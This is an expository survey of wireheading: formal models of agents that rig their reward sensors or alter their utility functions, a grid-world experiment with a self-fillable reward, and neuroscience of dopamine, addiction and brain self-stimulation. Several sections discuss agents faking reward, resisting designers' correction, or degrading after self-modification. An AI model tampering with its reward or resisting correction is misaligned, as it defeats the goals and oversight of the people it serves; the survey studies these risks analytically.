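The function $d_s$, which Everitt and Hutter take from a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, describes any change to the reward before it reaches the agent. Normally $d_s$ leaves the reward unchanged, but if the agent has rigged its sensor, $d_s$ may return 1 whatever reward the judge sends.

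The agent could value an action $a$ by the reward it expects to receive, or by the states it expects to bring about:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} P(s \mid a)\,P(r \mid s)\,r, \qquad V_{\text{state}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

Suppose the agent expects to win 70% of its games and lose the rest. Playing honestly is then worth 0.4 by either formula. If the agent could instead spend the game rigging its sensor, and would lose as a result, rigging would be worth 1 by the first formula and −1 by the second.

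Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that maximises reward will rig its own sensors to increase that reward if it can. The argument applies most directly to agents that can predict the effect of rigging a sensor. A simple learner that only repeats actions that were rewarded before would have to discover the trick by accident.

Everitt and Hutter compare the two agents to people deciding whether to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users pleasant illusions for life. The agent that maximises reward would enter, but the agent that values states of the world would not.

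### Counterfeit utility

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems will try to protect their measure of utility from corruption. He called faked success "counterfeit utility". Forged money is similar because the forger gets the sign of having provided something valuable without providing it.

An agent has to judge any change to itself by the goals it has now. If an agent that loves books considers adopting the goal of burning them, it can foresee that its future self would destroy what it now values, so it refuses. An agent that wants to win at chess has the same reason to refuse a change that would only make it feel it had won.

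Omohundro allows three exceptions in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper. An agent would change its utility function if its goal were about that function, for example if it wanted the stored function to have the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal this desire to its opponents to deter them.

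He qualifies this with the example of a chess robot, which will probably have a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in that register as large as possible, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. He says the problem disappears if the goal refers to what people actually want to happen in the world.

So Omohundro's argument doesn't imply that advanced systems will never tamper with their rewards. A robot that values the number in its reward register will guard that goal just as carefully, and keep increasing the number. To avoid this, designers have to write a goal about the world, which is hard when the goal is something like making people happy. If the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't interpret, they may not even know how to refer to a win in the goal they write.

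### Three ways to judge a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. At each time step $t$, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will use next. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 in every situation.

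They compare three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Writing $h_k$ for everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor, which makes later utility count less, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right].$$

The other two judge the whole future by their present utility function:

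$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right].$$

An *ignorant* agent expects to keep acting as it does now even if it changes its goal, while a *realistic* agent expects its later actions to follow the new goal.

Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so an agent's discounted total is at most 10. Playing chess without typing the command earns 0.5 per step. After typing it, the agent is indifferent between moves, and from the next step on it earns 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

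| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it might then care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, and be hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident, while the realistic agent is the only one that refuses to type it.

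Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only modify itself in ways that keep its behaviour optimal by its original utility function. This doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still rewrite its code to run faster.

They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because it maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. The results about the other two agents are more informative, because they show that a designer can create an agent that ruins its own goal just by having it use its future utility function instead of its current one, or by leaving self-modification out of its predictions.

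### What a realistic agent might still do

The realistic chess agent will not change its utility function, but in the example that function is just the reward it receives, so the agent could alter the chess program to report wins. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rule this out. An agent can keep its goal intact and still wirehead if the goal refers to a signal it can fake.

Everitt and Hutter try to solve this second problem without asking designers to write down the whole utility function. Their agent treats rewards as *evidence* about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. This isn't enough by itself, because an agent that always trusts its rewards will conclude, after rigging its sensor, that it is in an excellent state. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does.

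They therefore let the agent take an action only if two predictions of its reward match in every state that could result. One prediction comes from its knowledge of how the world works, including its own sensors, and the other from its beliefs about which states are valuable. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which positions count as wins, and gives any state a 50% chance of being worth 1. It is certain, however, that a rigged sensor will report 1. The two predictions put the chance of a reward of 1 at 100% and 50%, so the agent may not rig the sensor.

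The restriction still lets the agent learn from rewards that haven't been altered. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. They prove that the restricted agent chooses actions by the expected value of states, as judged by its current beliefs. But their formal model covers only a single action, and they leave open how to give an agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever its sensors are working.

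Realistic agents also resist correction, because their reason for leaving their original utility function alone is also a reason to stop the designers from fixing a mistake in it. An agent that is supposed to refine its utility function as it learns might even modify itself so that it no longer learns.

Some researchers doubt that rational machines will choose not to alter their own rewards. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy surveys the literature and concludes that wireheading in self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity "remains an unsolved problem". The formal results partly support him. They show that some agents would choose not to tamper, but designers don't yet know how to give such an agent a goal that the designers would be happy to leave unchanged.

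### Nearly optimal agents

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best action, which limited agents can't do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that are only nearly optimal. At the start, such an agent's plan is worth at most $\epsilon$ less than the best plan. By step $t$, the expected value it loses from then on, compared with going back to its original way of choosing, can be as large as

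$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This is because the agent discounts the future. At the start, it counts a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so a large loss can fit within the small error $\epsilon$ if it comes late enough. The second term is there because the agent can't lose more than the maximum.

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at first, about 1 by step 23, and the full 10 from step 45. The agent might plan to behave perfectly for 44 steps and then turn into an agent that achieves nothing. Discounted to the start, all the reward after step 44 is worth less than 0.1, so this plan counts as nearly optimal.

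If an agent can't modify itself and comes within 0.1 of the best possible result in every situation, its loss never exceeds 0.1. Self-modification removes this protection because later versions of the agent don't have to meet the same standard. Tětek and colleagues prove that the worst case can be about this bad, but they don't claim that it is typical. They also note that the loss doesn't matter to someone who truly discounts the future as the agent does. It matters if designers want good long-term results and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

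Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With the same discounting, it loses at most 0.2, however much time has passed. The agent judges every change by its almost correct utility function, so it has no reason to adopt a worse one.

This is reassuring only if the substitute goal stays close to the true value in every situation, and a chess program's piece count doesn't.

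### Selection against self-deception

Animals face a similar problem, since drugs can imitate the signals that normally accompany food or sex. Tomasik (2014) suggests that natural selection partly explains why animals don't wirehead more often. If a drug is common where a species lives, individuals that find it very rewarding will neglect food and mates and leave fewer offspring. Over many generations, the species should come to find the drug less rewarding. Tomasik thinks boredom also helps prevent wireheading, because an animal without it might keep using one source of reward until it died of exhaustion.

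He also doubts that wireheading would be common, even without selection against it. Simple animals don't know how to fake their rewards. More sophisticated animals get some of their rewards from beliefs, and they can't choose what to believe. An animal running from a predator can't calm itself by deciding that it is lying on a beach.

People understand how they could deceive themselves, but they also care about more than their own happiness. Tomasik imagines a parent whose utility is their own happiness plus half of each child's. Suppose the parent's happiness is 5 and each of two children's is 8, which gives the parent a utility of 13. An experience machine would raise the parent's happiness to 10, but the neglected children's would fall to 2 each, which would lower the parent's utility to 12, so the parent refuses to enter. Once inside, however, the parent would believe the children were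 perfectly happy and would be glad to have entered. Tomasik concludes that it matters whether an agent judges an action by the beliefs and values it has before the action or after it, which is close to the difference between realistic and hedonistic agents.

Tomasik calls his argument speculative. The part about selection applies only to temptations that ancestors met often enough for resistance to spread, which excludes electrodes implanted in the brain. Researchers could test this part by comparing how hard animals from two populations of the same species will work for a natural drug that only one population has long lived alongside.

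### A capped reward that agents could fill themselves

If an agent can get only a limited reward by tampering, and more by doing its task, it should have no incentive to tamper instead of working. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a limit keeps agents that learn by trial and error from doing so. In DoorKey, the first of two tasks, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. An agent that reaches the goal quickly gets a reward close to 1.

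The agent also has three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need is a number $h_k$ between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive is

$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2,$$

which starts at $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. At each step the agent receives the reduction in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$, as an extra reward. If picking up the key takes one need from 0.5 to 0, for example, the reward is 0.25. When the need grows back, the agent loses reward.

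Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

The drive can't be negative, so no behaviour can produce more than 0.75 in relief. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds when later rewards count for less.

Metoyer then changed an action that normally does nothing so that it reset all three needs to zero. The agent earns the full 0.75 reward at once if it uses this action at the start. Later uses earn back only the reward the agent lost as its needs grew again. In KeyCorridor, the second task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

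The agents learned by PPO, an algorithm that gradually makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. "Normalised" in the table means that the algorithm rescaled the differences between actual and expected outcomes within each batch of experience. A run counts as solved if the agent's average success rate over the last tenth of training was at least 90%.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalised | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
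|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, the agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. Agents rewarded only for the task solved it in 11 of 20 runs in the setting of the first row. The extra reward therefore greatly helped agents that had to earn it, but agents that could fill it themselves did worse than those with no extra reward.

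This was a failure of learning, because solving the task would have earned more reward. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer found the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task and calculated what an agent would earn by following it and pressing reset once or twice. In the settings where agents had the reset action, the total was at least 1.46 on every layout. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, they earned only about 0.7.

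The agents' behaviour was still close to random at the end of training, so it would also be misleading to say that they simply learned to press the reset. At the slower growth rate they used it in 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door.

Metoyer suggests that the agent has little to gain from the extra reward, while the frequent small rewards for pressing the reset drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. An agent that acts at random already presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and probably collects most of the available relief. Consistent with this explanation, nearly all the agents in DoorKey reached the goal at some point early in training, but few learned to do it reliably. Metoyer didn't test the explanation, but an experiment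 could, by relieving the needs at random times that the agent doesn't control. If agents still failed, the cause would be the frequent relief rather than their control over it.

A penalty of 0.1 for each press solved the problem in the one setting where Metoyer tried penalties, DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation. Agents solved all 20 runs, compared with 3 of 20 when the penalty was 0.01, although they learned more slowly than agents without the reset. Metoyer calls the 0.1 penalty modest, and it is small compared with the reward for reaching the goal. But an agent that pressed at random for a whole episode would lose about 9, far more than it could gain from the relief.

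Metoyer predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would leave the task unsolved in most runs. This was one of 9 hypotheses, out of 23, that the results didn't support. Metoyer wrote down the predictions before each of the last four rounds of experiments, and from the third round on also recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal later changes. No outside service confirmed the times, so readers have to take Metoyer's word for them. The calculation that solving the task yields more reward came after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, but the real agents saw only part of it.

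The large differences between agents with and without the reset are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from a single author, two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages agents to keep trying random actions, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents behave almost at random. Metoyer mentions that something similar might happen when developers train language models, but has no evidence for it. Metoyer also uses hunger only as an illustration and makes no claim about evolved rewards. Natural selection may have protected those rewards against any easy reset that an animal's ancestors often encountered.

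## What dopamine signals

The designer of a simulated agent writes its reward, but researchers who study an animal have to infer its rewards from its behaviour and brain. Much of their evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into regions involved in motivation and learning. Since the 1990s, the leading theory has been that brief changes in dopamine release signal errors in the animal's predictions of reward, not pleasure as is popularly believed.

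### Three trials worked by hand

A learner with a value function doesn't have to wait for all the future reward to arrive before correcting its estimates, because each step already brings some news. If it moves from one situation to the next and receives a reward $r$ on the way, its *reward prediction error* is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}).$$

As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first two terms are the reward the learner has received and the reward it now expects, and the last is the reward it expected before. As in Q-learning, the learner then adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the error to its old estimate, $V(\text{now})$. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and the chess program KnightCap used a form of it.

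In a simple example, a thirsty monkey sees a light come on and gets a drop of juice one step later. The juice is worth 1, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and the learning rate is $\alpha = 0.2$. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the monkey expects almost nothing beforehand.

At first the light has no value, so the first drop of juice produces an error of 1 and the light's value rises to 0.2. The second drop produces an error of 0.8 and raises the value to 0.36. After ten drops the value is 0.89, and it keeps approaching 1. By then the juice produces little error, but the light produces a large one, because it leads the monkey to expect juice.

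| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | no light | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Trained monkey, juice arrives | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Trained monkey, no juice | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this kind of arithmetic with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate when the juice would have come, even though that was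 more than a second after the light and nothing in between marked the time.

Dopamine neurons fire at a steady background rate, so a burst can signal a positive error and a pause a negative one. Interpreted this way, the recordings match all three rows of the table.

The model fits the recordings less well when the timing of the juice changes. In other recordings that Schultz and colleagues cite, the neurons responded again when juice came half a second early or late, but they paused at the usual time only when it was late. Schultz and colleagues say their model accounts for changes in timing, but their printed equations give each moment after the light a value that doesn't depend on whether the juice has already come. After early juice, the model therefore still predicts juice at the usual time and produces an error of −1 when none arrives. To fit the recordings, it would have to count the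 early juice as the predicted juice.

### A correction to an estimate of a proxy

If this account is right, dopamine bursts don't measure pleasure. A thirsty monkey presumably still enjoys juice after a week of training, but its dopamine neurons have stopped responding to it. The bursts don't measure fitness either, since an expected drop of juice does the monkey as much good as an unexpected one.

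The error $\delta$ corrects $V$, an estimate of future $r$. The reward $r is itself a proxy, because natural selection made juice rewarding to animals whose ancestors benefited from drinking such things. Schultz and colleagues note that artificial systems face the same learning problem, except that their rewards depend on "design goals". The correction works the same way whatever the reward is, so it would train a monkey just as efficiently to seek a sweet drink with no food value, as long as the taste still produced a reward.

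The signal also doesn't show what kind of reward has arrived. Schultz and colleagues found each of the responses they describe in 55% to 80% of the neurons, and the neurons fired the same way for a morsel of apple as for juice. The neurons mostly didn't respond to unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal that learned only from this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Other parts of the brain presumably distinguish between rewards.

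### Adding an error with a laser

The recordings show that the firing of dopamine neurons varies with prediction errors, but they don't show that this firing causes animals to learn. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes the evidence of those years as "largely, if not entirely, correlative", because researchers had no way to control these neurons precisely. Drugs that alter dopamine act for far too long to imitate a burst of firing that lasts less than a second.

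Optogenetics made a better test possible. Researchers use a virus to give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then make those neurons fire by shining a laser through a fibre in the brain. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used this method on rats in an experiment based on *blocking*.

Blocking occurs when an animal fails to learn about a cue because another cue already predicts the reward. Suppose a rat has learned that a sound means sugar water, and a lamp then starts flashing whenever the sound plays. The sound already has a value of 1, so the sugar water produces an error of $1 - 1 = 0$. The rat therefore learns little about the lamp, even though the lamp flashes before the sugar water every time. If dopamine bursts act as prediction errors, adding a burst when the sugar water arrives should make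 the rat learn about the lamp.

The rats had 14 or 15 sessions with the sound, then four days with the sound and the lamp together. On those days, one group received a second of laser pulses with each delivery of sugar water. One control group got the same pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein, and another had the protein but got the pulses between trials. A day later, Steinberg and colleagues tested all the rats with the lamp alone, without sugar or laser.

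When the lamp first appeared, the rats that had received dopamine stimulation with their sugar spent more time at the sugar port than either control group. Averaged over three appearances, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.055$). By contrast, a separate experiment without lasers, which confirmed that the procedure produces blocking, found a clear difference over three appearances but not on the first alone. The evidence for unblocking therefore depends heavily on a single presentation of the lamp to each rat.

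The results on negative errors are stronger. Steinberg and colleagues trained rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then gave them plain water or nothing. Rats normally lose interest quickly, but those whose dopamine neurons were stimulated with a laser when the sugar was due kept coming to the port much more. Some of this difference remained the next day, without the laser. The stimulated rats still came less often than they had for real sugar, so the laser may not have fully cancelled the natural pause in firing.

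To check whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar water better, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons while rats drank one of two flavours, grape or tropical punch. The rats didn't come to prefer the flavour paired with stimulation.

The stimulation could also have been a separate reward that the lamp came to predict, since the same rats would poke their noses into a hole to switch on the laser. Steinberg and colleagues reply that a rat doesn't form a separate prediction for each cue, because if it did, blocking would never occur. But a rat with one shared prediction would still learn about the lamp if the sugar were worth 1 and the stimulation added 0.5, because it would receive more than it expected. The flavour test is better evidence against the objection, because an added reward should have made the flavour more attractive too.

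Other experiments suggest that animals learn from the dopamine bursts that occur when the outcome arrives. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that what mice learned depended on the dopamine signal after the outcome, which matched the prediction error, and not on the signal before it, which matched the value the mice expected.

### A drug that is always better than expected

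Many addictive drugs raise dopamine by acting on the brain's chemistry, however well the user predicts their effects. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what this would do to a temporal-difference learner. For a drug, he replaced the usual error with

$$\delta = \max\left\{\gamma^{d}\left[R + V(\text{next})\right] - V(\text{now}) + D,\; D\right\}.$$

Here $R$ is the drug's ordinary reward, $D$ is the extra surge of dopamine, and $\gamma^d$ discounts for a delay $d$. In Redish's simulation of choices between a drug and another reward, $R$ was 1 and $D$ was only 0.025.

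The surge is small but has a large effect in the long run, because the error can never fall below $D$. Suppose there is no discounting and the learner corrects its estimates by a tenth of each error. The value of a natural reward of 1 rises towards 1 and levels off. The value of taking the drug passes 1 after 36 doses, then rises by 0.0025 with every further dose.

| Times received | Value before a natural reward | Value before the drug |
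|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

If the formula added $D$ but let the error fall below $D$, the value would settle at 1.025, and the drug would have the same effect as a slightly larger reward.

Redish's agent chooses each option in proportion to its estimated value. Offered a choice between the drug and a natural reward worth 2, it would take the drug about 37% of the time after 100 doses and 63% after 1,000, although the drug's ordinary reward remains 1. Unlike an agent that tampers with its reward, Redish's agent gets less reward than it could, because the drug has distorted the signal it uses to correct its estimates.

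The model accounts for several facts about addiction. When the cost of a reward rose in the simulations, the agent's choices of drugs fell about half as steeply as its choices of natural rewards. Real drug use also responds relatively weakly to price. People choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger sum of money, which may be why some treatment programmes that pay patients with vouchers succeed. Redish predicts that vouchers will work best early on, before the drug's value has risen far.

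He also predicted that dopamine would respond both to a cue for cocaine and to the cocaine itself, even in experienced animals. With a natural reward, the response to the reward itself disappears as the animal gains experience. Measurements in rats had already shown both responses. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests of the idea in humans are "more equivocal".

Redish's model also predicts that cocaine should never show blocking, because if cocaine always produces a positive error, animals should learn about any new cue that comes before it. Experiments later contradicted this by finding blocking with drugs, and newer models had to explain it. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) addresses blocking and also amends Redish's equations by adding a reward threshold that rises after long drug use.

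The model also mispredicts the effect of early punishment. Suppose an animal's first dose comes with a shock worth −5. Without the lower limit, the error would be $1 - 5 + 0.025 = -3.975$, and the animal would learn to stay away. With the limit, the error is 0.025, so even this dose makes the drug more attractive. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts* points out that real animals ignore such harm only after prolonged drug use. In its own model, an animal evaluates drug-taking at several levels, from abstract plans to detailed habits. Early punishment quickly makes the abstract plan unattractive, so the animal stops before a strong habit forms.

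Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug really grows without limit. In one variant he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, which leaves 37% of its effect after 100 doses. The values stayed finite, and the simulations otherwise behaved much as before. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still calls it a leading hypothesis that drugs cause a positive error each time someone takes them, but in the version it describes, the response to drug cues rises towards a maximum.

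### "Wanting" and "liking"

Long before optogenetics, other experiments had cast doubt on the idea that dopamine is pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and most of his colleagues held this view in the 1980s. Another neuroscientist, Roy Wise, had proposed that the brain translates dopamine signals into feelings of pleasure and euphoria.

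In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson describe an odd implication of the idea that dopamine is pleasure. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. If dopamine were pleasure, addicts would then enjoy their drug more and need less of it, but nobody thinks this happens.

Berridge and Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure of a reward when it comes, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour. The quotation marks separate this urge from wanting in the ordinary sense, which is having a goal one could state. A person can have such a goal without feeling the urge, and the urge can also arise for something the person has decided to avoid.

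Researchers measure "liking" in rats by putting something sweet or bitter in the animal's mouth and watching its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Researchers measure "wanting" by how hard the rat will work for the reward.

Changes in dopamine affect the two measures differently. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* summarises experiments in which a toxin destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum and nucleus accumbens, two of dopamine's main targets. The rats showed as much "liking" for sweetness as before. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes the reverse experiments, in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food, ate more and worked harder for it, but their "liking" reactions did not reliably change.

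Raised dopamine doesn't seem to change which foods an animal prefers. *Putting desire on a budget* reports that when food is free, animals with altered dopamine choose the same foods as before. When the better food takes effort to get, more dopamine makes them more willing to work for it. Someone who tested rats only on food they had to work for might conclude that dopamine had made the food more attractive, when perhaps it had only made the effort matter less.

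The depletion experiments are strong evidence against the pleasure theory. If it were right, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine in those regions would hardly have reacted to sugar. The experiments are weaker evidence about rewards such as money or status, which have no equivalent of the lip-licking that tastes produce. Even for tastes, a facial reaction is only an outward sign of what a rat feels.

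"Wanting" fits fairly well into the theory of prediction errors. Redish compares it to the value function, since both guide choices, and argues that an animal needs accurate dopamine signals to learn what to want. But in his model dopamine changes values gradually through learning, while in Berridge and Robinson's theory it also makes a cue more attractive immediately.

One test would be to raise dopamine for the first time in rats that have already learned a task, then measure how hard they work before the next reward arrives. If they worked harder straight away, learning from a new prediction error couldn't explain the change.

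The distinction also means that an animal can pursue one proxy and enjoy another. This resembles the gap between decision utility and experienced utility, but Robson and Samuelson derive that gap from a single scale of feeling, while Berridge and Robinson attribute the difference between pursuit and enjoyment to separate brain systems.

### Values, associations and causes

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* says that the match between the 1997 recordings and the theory "still impresses newcomers to the field". Many researchers accept that dopamine bursts drive learning, but they now disagree about what animals learn from them. Some doubt that the bursts are prediction errors.

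Value is a single number, so an animal that has learned only the value of a lamp knows that something good is coming but not what. It could also learn that the lamp leads to sugar water. If sugar water later made the animal ill, it would lose interest in the lamp without having to relearn the lamp's value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that link dopamine to this second kind of learning. Researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which cues and events went together. The cues gained no value, but the rats came to associate them with whatever followed, even if that was another cue with no value.

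The evidence is mixed. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice and dopamine stimulation over one followed by juice alone, as they should if the dopamine signal adds value. Steinberg and colleagues also mention a study which found that dopamine helps make a cue desirable but isn't needed for learning what the cue predicts, almost the opposite of the result in rats. The experiments used different species and methods, so dopamine may well contribute to both kinds of learning. The debate was still active in 2025, when *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information* reviewed it.

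In the standard theory, animals learn *prospectively*, from how often a reward follows a given cue. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues made the more radical proposal that animals learn *retrospectively*. When something important happens, such as the arrival of food, the animal looks back at what came before it. In their model, called ANCCR, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

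The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows ten of those times, and food never comes without the bell. The chance that food follows the bell is only 10%, but the chance that the bell came before the food is 100%, which makes the bell a promising candidate for the cause.

To decide between the theories, Qian and colleagues tested how extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue. Suppose a tone comes before 40 drops of sugar water, and the experimenters then add 40 more drops, either without warning or after a different cue. In both cases, the share of drops that follow the tone falls from 100% to 50%, so a simple retrospective learner should lose the same amount of interest in the tone. A prospective learner should lose more interest when the extra drops come without warning, because it learns to expect sugar at any time, which makes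 the tone less informative. When the extra drops follow another cue, it only learns about that cue. Qian and colleagues found that the unannounced drops weakened the response more, as the prospective theory predicts.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR against this result. It argues that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as roughly interchangeable. If so, every drop in the second condition still follows what the animal treats as roughly the same cue, and the link between the tone and the reward weakens less. This is possible, since animals are known to generalise in this way, but the explanation came after the result. Researchers could test it with cues that animals confuse to different degrees. If it is right, the difference that Qian and colleagues found should shrink as the cues become easier to tell apart.

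*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a paper by supporters of retrospective learning, reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Mice that get a reward every ten minutes learn ten times as much from each one as mice that get a reward every minute. After an hour, both groups have learned about the same amount, even though the first has had six rewards and the second has had 60.

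The standard theory didn't predict this, because with a fixed learning rate, 60 rewards should teach an animal far more than six. But the formula for $\delta$ doesn't determine the learning rate $\alpha$, so a defender of the theory could make $\alpha$ depend on the time between rewards. The result therefore refutes the usual versions of the theory but doesn't rule out prediction errors altogether. It still favours the retrospective model, which explains the pattern without a special adjustment.

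Dopamine sometimes also rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, which the simplest prediction-error theory has trouble explaining. Once the animal has learned a perfectly predictable route, the value of its position should rise with each step by exactly the amount it expects, because the reward is discounted less as the delay shortens. That leaves no prediction error. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links these "ramps" to the timescale of the animal's environment.

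### From a neuron to a goal

Recording from a neuron shows when its firing changes, but in a simple task with one light and one drop of juice, several theories predict the same changes. The recent disputes therefore depend on experiments like that of Qian and colleagues, where the theories predict different changes.

In a trained monkey, a dopamine burst at the light looks just like the response to an inborn reward. Researchers can tell that the monkey had to learn the light's value only from earlier recordings, in which the same light produced no burst.

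Stimulating dopamine neurons shows that a burst at the right moment is enough to change what an animal does later. But a second of laser pulses makes many neurons fire together in an artificial pattern, so it doesn't prove that the brain's own smaller and more varied bursts have the same effect.

None of these methods alone can identify the reward $r$. Fruit juice is sweet, wet and high in calories, and a dopamine burst could depend on any of these properties. Researchers could separate sweetness from calories by giving animals a sweet drink without calories and a bland drink with many, then recording their dopamine responses and choices for several weeks. If both continued to depend on sweetness, then sweetness would better describe what the animals pursue. Researchers would still have to count the animals' offspring to find out whether pursuing sweetness serves their fitness.

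## Direct stimulation of reward circuits in animals and patients

In experiments by Steinberg and colleagues, rats poked their noses into a hole just to switch on a laser in their own brains. Psychologists had discovered this kind of behaviour sixty years earlier, using electrodes. The electrode experiments and those that followed show how animals behave when wireheading is possible.

### The discovery of self-stimulation

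In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner were stimulating rats' brains through implanted wires at McGill University in Montreal. According to a memoir of Olds from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he put a rat in an open space and pressed a button to give it a quarter of a second of current. The rat kept returning to the place where it had last been stimulated. In Olds's own account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, he and his colleagues already wanted to know whether animals would seek stimulation at some sites, although their main plan was to explore an area that controls sleep. Some other accounts nevertheless attribute the discovery to pure chance.

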